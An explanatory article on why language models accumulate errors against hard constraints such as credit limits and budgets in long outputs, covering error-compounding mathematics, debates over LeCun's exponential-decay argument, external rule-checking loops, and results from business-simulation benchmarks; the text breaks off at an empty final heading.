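# Why language models drift from hard constraints in long outputs, and how external rule-checking loops correct them

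## Long outputs and the rules they must obey

A large language model is a program that answers a request by producing text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. People use these models to write prose, but also to draw up ledgers, travel itineraries, staff rotas and budgets. These documents can run to hundreds of lines and must obey rules throughout. For example, a ledger's balances must follow from its entries, and an itinerary must stay within the traveller's budget. A model can get nearly every line right and still produce a document whose totals do not add up.

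### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens, short strings of characters that stand for words or parts of words. Most models get their tokens from a compression method called byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, show it on the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so it becomes "d" and the string shrinks to "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes "e", which leaves "ede". The same procedure on a large body of internet text yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most of the common words have their own token. But a number such as 1,385 may take several tokens, and the model has to get each of them right.

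At every point the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) walks through the smallest possible case: from the prefix "a" the model picks "b", from "a b" it picks "c", from "a b c" it picks "d". This is autoregressive generation, and it amounts to splitting the probability of a whole text into a chain of next-token probabilities:

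P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

There are two basic ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Greedy decoding does not guarantee the most probable whole text, because a slightly less likely token now may lead to a much more probable continuation. Finding the most probable text would mean comparing every possible text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Neither method changes tokens already written, so a model can only correct a mistake later in the text.

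A model's context is the text it can draw on. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Context windows* calls it a "working memory" and includes the model's response in it. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, and each turn's output becomes input for the next. A wrong figure therefore enters the context just as a right one does. Training prepares a model poorly for this because the model learns from correct text but then has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

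Baptista and colleagues point out that a model may give "2*2=5" a very low probability, but no hard constraint prevents it from writing it. They asked a model with three billion parameters for 473 × 45 and got 21385 instead of 21285. The same model answered correctly when the prompt included suitable worked examples. The model is tiny by current standards, so its mistake doesn't show how well the best models multiply. But larger models can make the same kind of error, a single wrong digit in an otherwise correct number, and worked examples still make the right digit more likely without making the wrong one impossible.

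### Rules that an output can break

A hard constraint is a requirement that an output either meets or breaks, and breaking it makes the output unacceptable. A soft constraint is a preference, and breaking it makes the output worse but still acceptable. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning tools for ordinary users, gives the example of a shift schedule in which a worker can take only one shift at a time, a hard constraint, and would like two consecutive days off, a soft one. Automated planning, the branch of computer science that searches for sequences of actions, has long used this distinction. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) built it into the field's standard language for describing problems, so that users could attach hard and soft conditions to the goal and to the states a plan passes through on the way.

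Lee and colleagues observe that prompts influence a model without enforcing anything, which puts them closer to soft constraints. Even a rule phrased as an order, such as "Never exceed the credit limit", only makes the model more likely to write lines that respect the limit, and it can still write lines that break it.

Hard constraints differ in how much of the document a test has to cover. Most of the constraints in ledgers and plans fall into four kinds.

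| What the rule covers | Example | What a test has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| A single step | Each purchase has a valid date | That line alone |
| A running total | The card balance never exceeds $2,000 | That line and all earlier charges and payments |
| A deadline | The electricity bill is due on the 15th | The calendar and the list of unpaid bills |
| The finished whole | The shares of a budget sum to 100% | The complete document |

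A purchase dated 31 June is always an error, but whether a $620 purchase is allowed depends on what is already on the card. In *PlanningBench*, a system that generates planning problems, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this second kind of requirement "stateful" because it depends on earlier actions and on what has accumulated. In *DeepPlanning*, a set of travel and shopping tasks, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish local constraints, such as a hotel having a washing machine, from global ones, which restrict the solution as a whole. A total budget is global because a trip can exceed it even if each hotel is a sensible choice.

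A missed deadline is harder to spot in a text because the error is a missing line, not a wrong one. If the electricity payment is due on the 15th, a ledger without it is in order on the 14th but in breach on the 16th. The budget shares, which must total 100%, can't be checked until the list is complete. Housing at 45%, food at 30% and transport at 20% are all acceptable so far, and the last entry determines whether the total is right.

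Planners have precise forms for such rules. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that puts them into plain English, uses conditions that must hold in every state, in at least one state, or at some point after another condition has held. The credit limit must hold in every state. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) has examples of the other two forms that a ledger needs. In one, a truck must deliver a package within 40 units of time; in another, the truck must also be at a particular depot at the end. The two rules interact, since a truck that passes through the depot on its way to the customer delivers on time but then has to drive back.

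Rules that apply to a whole sequence can also change which early steps make sense. In one puzzle from Mantenoglou and colleagues, an agent on a grid of rooms must reach a red ball, and the shortest plan takes 4 actions. Three rules are then added: the green door must stay locked throughout, the agent must visit a certain room, and after that visit a purple box must at some point be in another room. The shortest plan now takes 14 actions, and the obvious way to start, walking to the green door and unlocking it, breaks a rule.

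### State and transcript

Checking a running total or a deadline requires facts that the line being checked may not contain, such as the current balance, the bills still due, and the money left. These facts are the state, and the text written so far is the transcript. They are easy to confuse because a ledger usually prints a balance beside each entry, but that printed balance is part of the transcript and can be wrong.

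An ordinary ledger program keeps the card's balance in a variable and updates it with each purchase, so it would still have the current balance even if it lost every earlier entry. A language model without tools has no such variable. Whenever the balance matters, the model has to recover it from the transcript, either by reading the last balance it wrote or by adding up the entries again. Reading the last balance is faster but repeats any earlier mistake, while adding up the entries can introduce new ones.

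Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside models for something like the program's variable. Their task describes seven boxes and their contents, applies a few changes ("Put the watch into Box 1"), and then asks what one box contains. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the model's internal activations at the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether a given object was in the box in question reached nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Probes for where each mentioned object was, across all the boxes, stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance. The model had gathered the facts about the box in question by that point, but the probes found no full inventory. A simple probe can miss information stored in a more complex form, and the models in the study answered without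 writing out any working. Still, the result is consistent with the model working out the balance when it is needed.

Copying a long list also requires keeping track of state. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into computer code. A program would keep its place with a counter, but a model has to work out from the text, at every token, which numbers it has already copied. With 100 numbers, the model gpt-oss-120b made a perfect copy in every run. With 300 numbers, none of the 11 models made a perfect copy in 2,200 runs, and the result was the same with 500. Limits on output length may explain part of this, since the best attempts at 500 numbers broke off at around 260 to 270. The researchers also note a property of numbers that matters for any ledger. Grammar and meaning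 help a writer recover from a small slip in a sentence, but the digits around a wrong digit don't help in this way.

A model can still keep track of exact values over a long task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint, through a chain of 196 dependent calls to small programs. The programs did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. On one provider's servers, it produced the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer. Another 71 runs produced no answer, including some that the researchers aborted during development. Success depended on keeping the model's own written reasoning in its context from turn to turn; without it, the same model with the same prompt collapsed. When the model passed on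 a wrong number, every later value was also wrong.

A model can recover only information that is still in its context, and software often trims the context. Anthropic's interface removes earlier reasoning from the conversation history by default on some older Claude models and keeps it on most newer ones. When a conversation approaches the context window's limit, a feature called compaction can replace its earlier parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out a balance and the entries used to calculate it, the model can't recover that balance.

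Having a program track the state avoids this difficulty. In the simulated town of *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), language models decide what the inhabitants do, and ordinary code tracks the money. Each inhabitant's balance must change by exactly the sum of their transactions. Across 91 runs, the total money in the system matched the sum of all balances at all 41,328 recorded points. The models may have spent unwisely, but their mistakes could not corrupt the accounts.

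### A ten-dollar slip

A model without tools is writing the ledger for a credit card with a $2,000 limit and a $1,200 balance. It adds a $185 purchase and writes the new balance as $1,375 instead of $1,385. Some lines later, it adds a $620 purchase to $1,375, gets $1,995, and approves the purchase, although the correct total of $2,005 exceeds the limit.

| Entry | Amount | Balance in the model's text | True balance |
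|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Purchase | $185 | $1,375 | $1,385 |
| Purchase | $620 | $1,995 | $2,005 |

The card is now $5 over its limit. The second addition and the comparison with the limit are both correct, but they start from a wrong balance. Anyone who checked only the last line against the one above it would find no error. Catching the breach requires recomputing the balance from the amounts.

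The $10 error led to a breach because the card was nearly full, even though the error had not grown between the two purchases. The text implied that $625 of credit was left when the true figure was $615, so the model would wrongly allow any purchase above $615 and up to $625. If the purchase had been $500, both balances would have stayed under the limit and the error would have remained unnoticed in the ledger, where it could have distorted a later decision. An equal error in the other direction, to $1,395, would have broken no limit but would have led the model to reject a legitimate purchase of $610.

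A longer ledger gives a model more chances to make such slips. Drift is a growing gap between what a model generates and what the constraints require. Budget drift is drift in a running total, where small deviations in single steps add up until the total breaks a limit or the accounts no longer reconcile. For example, Yuan, Farnan and colleagues (2026) report in *PersonaLedger*, a system for generating artificial card histories, that a model overpaid after miscomputing a balance.

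### Propose, check, correct

The remedy is to move the bookkeeping to a checker, a program outside the model that holds the state and tests each proposed step against written rules. Here, a step is a purchase with a date and an amount. When the model proposes the $185 purchase, the checker does the addition itself and stores $1,385, so the slip cannot occur. When the model proposes $620, the checker computes $2,005, rejects the entry and leaves the balance unchanged. It then returns a violation report, a message that identifies which rule the step would break and by how much. In this case, the report shows that the purchase would put the card $5 over its limit and that $615 of credit remains. With the report in its context, the model proposes something else, perhaps a smaller purchase or a payment first. If the new step passes, the checker updates the state, and the model continues to the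 next entry from a correct balance.

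## Measuring how small errors add up

A tester who counts correct steps would give the model one out of two for the card ledger with the $10 error, while a tester who grades the ledger as a whole would mark it as failed. Neither score records that the balance was $10 too low.

### What to record

Step accuracy is the share of steps that a model carries out correctly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, count a step as correct if the model updates the previous state correctly, even when that state was already wrong. Whole-sequence success is a stricter measure, the share of outputs with no errors at all. The horizon is the number of steps a model can complete without any error at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

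Measuring errors in a running total also requires recording the gap between the model's figure and the true one after every step, including its sign. In the card ledger, the gap is −$10 after both purchases. The sign matters because a later slip of +$10 would close the gap, while another of −$10 would double it. A log of only the slips' sizes would show two $10 slips in either case.

High step accuracy is compatible with almost any rate of whole-sequence success. If a model writes 100 ledgers of 100 lines each and gets 100 of the 10,000 lines wrong, its step accuracy is 99%, but the number of flawless ledgers depends on how the errors are spread across the ledgers.

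| Where the 100 errors fall | Step accuracy | Flawless ledgers |
|---|---|---|
| One in every ledger | 99% | 0 |
| Independently, at random | 99% | about 37 |
| All in the same ledger | 99% | 99 |

A tester needs to know where errors occur as well as how many there are. As an easy way to get at this, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recommends choosing a checkpoint in advance, such as line 50, and recording for each run whether everything up to that point is correct.

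### From step accuracy to horizon

Take a model that gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. The horizon at success rate s is the n for which pⁿ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula on the assumptions that step accuracy is constant, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. It gives these approximate horizons:

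| Step accuracy | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

Raising per-line accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the error rate to a tenth and makes the horizon ten times as long. Demanding more certainty shortens the horizon just as drastically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same mathematics to software tasks and gives the rule that doubling the length squares the success rate, so a model that gets half of its 69-line ledgers right will get a quarter of its 138-line ledgers right.

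The same formula also gives the step accuracy needed to reach a target success rate. For a 365-line ledger to be flawless 99 times out of 100, the step accuracy must be 0.99 to the power 1/365, which allows about one error in 36,000 lines. Ordinary test sets are too small to confirm such a rate line by line.

### How a running total drifts

The formula pⁿ accounts for the number of errors but not their size. Size matters for a budget, and deviations in opposite directions partly cancel, so budget drift needs a separate derivation.

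A step's deviation is the amount by which it exceeds its share of the budget, and is negative if the step uses less than its share. Suppose the deviations have mean m and standard deviation d, which measures their typical spread around the mean. Means add up, so the total deviation after n steps has mean nm. If the deviations are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up too, so the total has variance nd² and standard deviation d√n.

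Suppose a model plans daily spending and goes over by $3 a day on average, with a spread of $20.

| Days | Mean total deviation | Spread | Chance of being over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $20 | 56% |
| 10 | $30 | $63 | 68% |
| 90 | $270 | $190 | 92% |
| 365 | $1,095 | $382 | 99.8% |

The last column assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve, which is usually a good approximation for sums of many independent amounts. On any one day, the $3 bias is small compared with the noise, so the chance of overspending is close to 50%. But the accumulated bias grows in proportion to n, while the total noise grows only with √n. The two are equal when nm = d√n, or after (d/m)² steps, which is about 44 days here, and from then on the bias is larger.

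Making the model more consistent would not help. With half the noise, the total error after 90 days would be $270 ± $95, and the plan would be over budget in more than 99% of runs. Removing the bias and keeping the noise would lower that to 50%.

A bias of $3 a day is hard to see in a single 90-day run. The average daily deviation over 90 days has a standard error of d/√n, or $2.11, so an average of $3 is less than two standard errors from zero. Reaching two standard errors takes about 178 days of data, which a tester can get from two 90-day runs.

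The estimate depends on the daily deviations being independent. If the model makes the same deviation every day, perhaps because it misread a price at the start, the deviations don't cancel and the spread grows as nd, reaching $1,800 after 90 days instead of $190.

A limit that applies every day is also harder to keep than one that applies only at the end. A plan with no bias and a $200 reserve finishes beyond the reserve in about 15% of runs, but exceeds it at some point in roughly a quarter of them, because some runs go over and come back.

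### The argument that long outputs are doomed

The formula pⁿ also underlies a well-known argument that language models cannot produce long correct outputs. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, made it at a debate in March 2023 and repeated it in later talks. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with length. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

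Training can make e smaller, but for any fixed e above zero, the chance of an error-free answer still approaches zero as the answer gets longer. At e = 1%, half of all answers contain an error after about 70 tokens, or a few ledger lines. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three premises: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them.

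The probability that a sequence contains no errors is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where each e is the chance of an error at that position given that everything before it is correct. This holds even when errors are dependent. How quickly the probability falls with length depends on how these conditional error rates change along the sequence. If they stay above some fixed positive value, the probability decays at least exponentially. If they shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the position, it falls only as a power of the length. The argument for exponential decay therefore depends more on the assumption of a constant error rate than on independence.

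### Does the error rate stay constant?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, say it does not, because tokens differ. A few key tokens depend on distant context, such as factual claims and references back to earlier text. Grammar and the neighbouring words largely determine the rest. With k key tokens among n, they write

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They estimate from earlier studies that key tokens make up 5% to 10% of a text, and argue that the error rate of the other tokens approaches zero as context builds up. A 1,000-token output has a 0.004% chance of being flawless if every token has a 1% error rate, but a 40% chance if only 90 tokens have that error rate and the rest are always right.

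If k, the number of key tokens, grows in proportion to n, this is still exponential decay, only slower. To avoid exponential decay in n, k has to grow more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues work out three such cases. Success falls as a power of n if k grows like log n, decays exponentially in √n if k grows like √n, and levels off if k stops growing. They hypothesise that k does grow more slowly than n, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. The 5% to 10% figure doesn't support the hypothesis either, since a stable share of key tokens means that k grows in proportion to n. A ledger looks like an unfavourable case anyway, because every new line adds an amount and a balance that must be right.

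In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) largely accept that reliability remains hard where the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. They look instead at the kinds of errors that occur, and expect a short list of recurring types within any one use where the tasks, tools and formats are fixed. One catalogue they cite sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another study, two error types made up 86% of failures on a set of programming problems. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the two types, AssertionError, typically means only that a test failed, whatever the reason.

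They also propose that the number of known failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. On their cautious estimate, finding ten more types takes about 220 times as many failures. Both this law and the finite list of types are assumptions, and the catalogues they use give only final counts, not how those counts grew. Someone building a checker needs only the weaker claim that a few types account for most errors. If most errors in a ledger are wrong sums, broken limits and missed due dates, a few rules can catch them at line 1,000 as well as at line 10.

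Curves of success against task length are hard to interpret as a test of a constant failure rate. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which the length of a task is the time a person needs for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.25, and a constant failure rate predicts 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell for every model.

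Zhao shows that this doesn't follow either, because such curves mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the ledgers in a set are easy, with a step accuracy of 0.999, and half are hard, with 0.98. At 100 lines, 52% of all the ledgers are flawless. A single constant error rate fitted to that figure predicts 4% at 500 lines, but the true figure is 30%, because almost all the flawless ledgers at that length are easy ones. The error rate seems to fall as the ledgers get longer, although it is constant within each one. In Zhao's analysis, even a rate that rises within each task can produce the curves that Hamilton fitted.

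Zhao compared identical steps in tasks of different lengths. Each task was a chain of small calculations in which each step used the previous result, and Qwen3-8B worked through 100 chains eight times at each length. It got all the steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573 of 800. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

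Both are small open models, and the chains are artificial. But Sinha and colleagues also found, in running sums, that step accuracy falls as a sequence gets longer. In these experiments, the error rate rises with length rather than staying constant as LeCun assumed, so step accuracy measured on short ledgers overstates how well the model will do on long ones.

### Errors that depend on each other

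*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple sketch in which every earlier error makes later ones more likely. The failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate after a correct start and c is the strength of the effect. With c = 0.05, the rate is eleven times as high at step 50 as at step 1. The sketch's values are not fitted to data. The product formula still gives the chance of a flawless sequence, since such a sequence contains no earlier errors, but the total number of errors changes because errors after the first come in clusters.

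A transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suppose that small errors in this weighing build up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Under these assumptions, accuracy on a task of length c depends on only two parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong.

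accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete form. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, it compares as follows with a constant error rate chosen to match it at length 100:

| Task length | Threshold model | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

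Accuracy stays near 100% at first, drops steeply, and then declines more slowly than an exponential. The early plateau matters most in practice, because a tester who sees 98% accuracy at length 50 and assumes a constant error rate would expect about 92% at length 200, but this model predicts 22%.

The formula assumes that the real model behaves like a perfect one with slightly wrong parameters, that a wrong token appears exactly when the error passes the threshold, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that their variance grows with the square of the length. The last assumption is the "nothing cancels" case from the budget example. Raju and Netrapalli report that a variance proportional to length, which independent errors would produce, fits about as well, so their data do not show how strongly the errors are correlated.

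The researchers tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and list reversal, using 200,000 prompts and three models from 2025. It fitted well in most cases, while the simple form (1 − r)ⁿ did not. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted when the prompt prescribed an algorithm. The researchers suspect that the model had been switching methods depending on the length of the numbers. The tasks resemble sums in a ledger, but the study covers nothing like choosing a hotel within a budget.

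### Recovery and resets

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) is evidence against the remaining premise, that a model cannot recover from an error. The researchers planted mistakes in models' reasoning on mathematics problems. Every model they tested recovered in some cases, though all but one did much worse than without the planted mistake.

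Whether a long output can recover from an error depends on what counts as correct. In a mathematics problem, only the final answer may matter, so a model can contradict an earlier line and still be right. Miranda proposes modelling this as a switch between two states, on track and off track. If a model goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the share of runs on track settles at r/(e + r). With e = 1% and r = 20%, that share is about 95%, however long the output. Miranda proposes fitting this model to real data but reports no results yet.

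When a hard constraint covers every line, a later correction doesn't undo a violation. A card that went over its limit on line 40 broke the rule even if a payment on line 41 brings it back under. The chance that all n lines are right is still 0.99ⁿ in this example. So LeCun's third premise, though false for many answers, is true for many ledgers unless something intervenes before the faulty line becomes final.

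Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, examines what a checker can change. An output of L tokens counts as acceptable if its distance from a reference answer stays within a tolerance. Drift uses up part of that tolerance and leaves less room for later errors. Majumdar proves an upper limit on success:

P(acceptable) ≤ γ(L) × e^(−εL)

Here ε is the minimum chance, at each token, of an error large enough to exceed the tolerance by itself, and γ(L) (unrelated to the gamma function above) is a factor of at most 1 that shrinks as drift accumulates. A checker that returns the text to zero drift raises γ(L), at best to 1, but does not change ε. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, the chance of success cannot exceed 37% even with perfect resets.

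This result depends on the strong assumptions that later tokens never undo an error, that errors add up, and that the checker finds and repairs every deviation. It is also only an upper bound, and a higher bound doesn't guarantee more successes. Majumdar adds that such a checker is realistic only where it can judge correctness from the text so far, as with code, and not where quality depends on the whole, as with a poem. A ledger is closer to code, since each balance follows from the previous balance and one amount.

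A loop that rejects a bad step before it enters the ledger can do better than a reset, because it also lowers the base error rate. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, the checker catches 95% of those errors, and the model then supplies a correct step. Only 0.05% of steps then contain an uncaught error, and the 50% horizon, the number of steps at which the chance of at least one such error reaches 50%, rises from 69 to about 1,386.

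Zhao's chains offer some experimental support for resets. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the true result of step 24, its error rates returned to those of a short chain. The improvement could have come from the shorter lists or from the absence of the model's own earlier reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Either way, the fresh start needed a correct intermediate value, which in a ledger has to come from outside the model.

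Regular corrections to a running total limit how long a bias can build up. Suppose a program compares actual spending with a 90-day budget every ten days and subtracts any overspending from the budget for the next ten. The gap then grows for only ten days at a time, reaching $30 ± $63 at each check instead of $270 ± $190 after 90 days. More frequent checks would shrink the gap further but require more computation.

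## How current models handle budgets and balances

A company can run out of money through bad decisions, such as buying stock that nobody wants, even if every line of its accounts is correct. It can also run out because someone added up the accounts wrongly and spent money that wasn't there. Both break the same hard constraint on its balance, but checking the arithmetic prevents only the second.

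Four tests from 2026 give a model some money and a simulated company to run. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses a software startup, and *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses another startup. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses online shops, and *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a consumer lender in a simulator called EnterpriseArena. The models work as agents, meaning they act by calling tools, such as one that sets a price or orders stock, and then see the results.

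| Test | Simulated time | Starting money | A run ends early if | Models and runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | $1 million | Cash falls below zero | 16 models, 3 runs each |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | ¥100,000 | The bank account is overdrawn on 10 mornings in a row | 18 models, 5 runs each |
| EnterpriseArena | 132 months | $15 million | Cash falls below zero | 11 models, 5 runs each for most |
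| YC-Bench | 1 year | $200,000 | The company goes bankrupt | 12 models, 3 runs each |

In all four, as in the simulated town described earlier, ordinary code does the bookkeeping, so a model can overspend but can't corrupt the accounts. These four therefore test a model's decisions more than its arithmetic. AccountingBench tests bookkeeping more directly, because models have to close a company's monthly books themselves.

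### Losing money with correct accounts

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a subscription startup that begins with no customers. Every simulated week, the agent can change prices, buy advertising, fund development and add computing capacity. Its score is the cash left on day 500. Costs usually come weeks before revenue, and the agent can't directly see what customers would pay or how satisfied they are.

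Only three of the 16 models finished above the starting $1 million, even counting just the best run of each.

| | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, in fourth place | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Hand-written rules, no language model | $15.8 million | |

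Across all models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first results in June, lists a best run of $47.1 million for Claude Fable 5 and no bankruptcies in two runs. The revised paper replaces those figures with the lower ones above.

The hand-written program beat every model by using a simple strategy. It keeps prices and usage quotas fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers tried many settings of its rules in the simulator and kept the best, while a model has to find its strategy during the run. The results of both the program and the models are far below $2.2 billion, the researchers' rough estimate of the upper limit.

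Models that stayed solvent did not necessarily make money. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even their best runs lost more than 60% of the starting money. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two runs and made $11.3 million in the third. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. A checker that blocked unaffordable spending might have prevented some of the bankruptcies, but it would not have helped the models find more customers.

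Some of the difference between the models involves how well they handle figures. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu had the agents forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which went bankrupt in every run. The two better forecasters wrote programs for this kind of work. On day 469 of its best run, Claude Fable 5 used one that combined payment dates, running costs and several assumptions about customer losses to project its cash to the end of the run.

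The researchers also shortened the test to 50 days, and every model they tried still finished below its starting balance. If the losses came mainly from errors slowly building up, shorter runs should have gone better. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a startup may need more than 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding customers.

### Results for late-2026 models

The newest models in these four papers date from around mid-2026, but Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses, has published results for later ones. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and pay a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. On the leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was first with an average final balance of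 $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models that made money in CEO-Bench, was fourth with $9,619.

For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, models thought up and ran 15 businesses with real money, and all 15 made a loss. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help.

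| Model | Average loss per business | Sales, all five businesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

The models stayed within their $1,000 budgets but still lost money, and the largest loss was $503. The model that sold nothing ranked first because it spent the least. The test ran for just over three days, which is too short to judge a business, but the ranking shows how a score based on money can reward inactivity.

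### Money in the wrong account

Overdrafts in E-Commerce Bench are more informative about state, because the agent's money sits in three places. All costs come out of the bank account immediately. When a customer's order ships, the platform holds the revenue in escrow for nine days, then moves it to a platform wallet, where it stays until the agent withdraws it to the bank account. For one typical order of 40 items, the agent pays ¥2,447 on the first day and gets the first money back on day 16.

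Suppose a business starts the morning with −¥300 in its bank account and ¥5,000 in its wallet. Withdrawing ¥1,000 from the wallet would bring the account to ¥700. If the agent doesn't make the withdrawal, the morning counts as overdrawn, and ten overdrawn mornings in a row end the run.

In the 90 runs, Fan and colleagues counted 177 overdrawn mornings, spread over 17 runs, ten of which went bankrupt. On 66 of those mornings (37%), the wallet held enough to cover the shortfall. The accounts were correct and the agent had already earned the money, so the overdraft persisted because the agent didn't transfer it, not because of bad trading or arithmetic. The software reminds the agent when the bank balance no longer covers the day's operating cost, but no tool reports how many overdrawn mornings have passed in a row. An agent that doesn't count them itself can't know how close it is to bankruptcy.

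A withdrawal from the wallet would not have covered the shortfall on the other 111 mornings. The researchers say agents usually went bankrupt by buying stock they never sold. Two GPT-5.5 runs ended by day 17, before any revenue had reached the wallet. In one Qwen3.5-Plus run, the agent filled four shops with stock in January, failed to sell enough of it, and went bankrupt in May. The account may have held enough money for each purchase at the time, in which case a checker that tested only the current balance would have accepted them all. Preventing bankruptcy would have required a rule covering the weeks ahead, such as keeping enough cash for the daily charges until the first revenue could arrive.

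Such a reserve comes at the cost of earnings. The three models that kept their bank accounts above ¥15,000 in every run finished sixth, tenth and eleventh in total assets. The two biggest earners, GPT-5.6 Sol with an average of ¥1.43 million and Claude Fable 5 with ¥805,000, held the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. GPT-5.5 came third despite going bankrupt in two of its five runs. As in CEO-Bench, a ranking by money therefore does not show how often a model broke the rule.

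### Closing the books and keeping notes

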